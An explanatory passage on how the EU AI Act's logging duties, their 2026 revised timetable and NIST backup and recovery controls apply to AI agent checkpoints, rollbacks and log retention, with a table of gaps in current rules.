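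The European Union's AI Act sets the firmest duties on logs, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, require the companies that provide and use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, changed the timetable.

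According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains these articles now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that patches code and issues refunds is probably not high-risk, but it might become so if the shop also let it assess customers' credit.

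Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act leaves data protection law in force, so the logging duty doesn't override it. Logging order numbers and no names makes it easier to comply with both. The six-month retention period for logs is much longer than the 30 days the shop keeps checkpoints, so the log needs its own store and expiry date.

| Duty | Closest official rule | What it leaves open for agents |
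|---|---|---|
| Protect saved copies | NIST CP-9 | Whether a saved conversation counts as a backup |
| Require two people to delete a copy | An optional addition to CP-9 | Frameworks that delete old checkpoints automatically |
| Return to a clean state | NIST CP-10 and the six agencies' advice on rollback | How to tell that a checkpoint is clean |
| Don't reuse old permissions | The agencies' warning about stale "allow" decisions | Approvals that a restore brings back |
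| Keep logs | The AI Act, for high-risk systems, and the agencies' advice to deny agents write access | Whether the log has to survive a rollback |
| Rebuild the model server's cache | No equivalent | The whole duty |

NIST's backup controls, the agencies' advice on resilience and the AI Act's logging articles don't mention agent checkpoints. Such a rule is most likely to appear in NIST's planned guidance on applying its control catalogue to agents. As of October 2026, the only outline the project had published was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications and doesn't act on other systems. Until the guidance for agents appears, an operator who wants an official basis for these rules has to treat each checkpoint as a backup under CP-9 and each restore as a recovery under CP-10.
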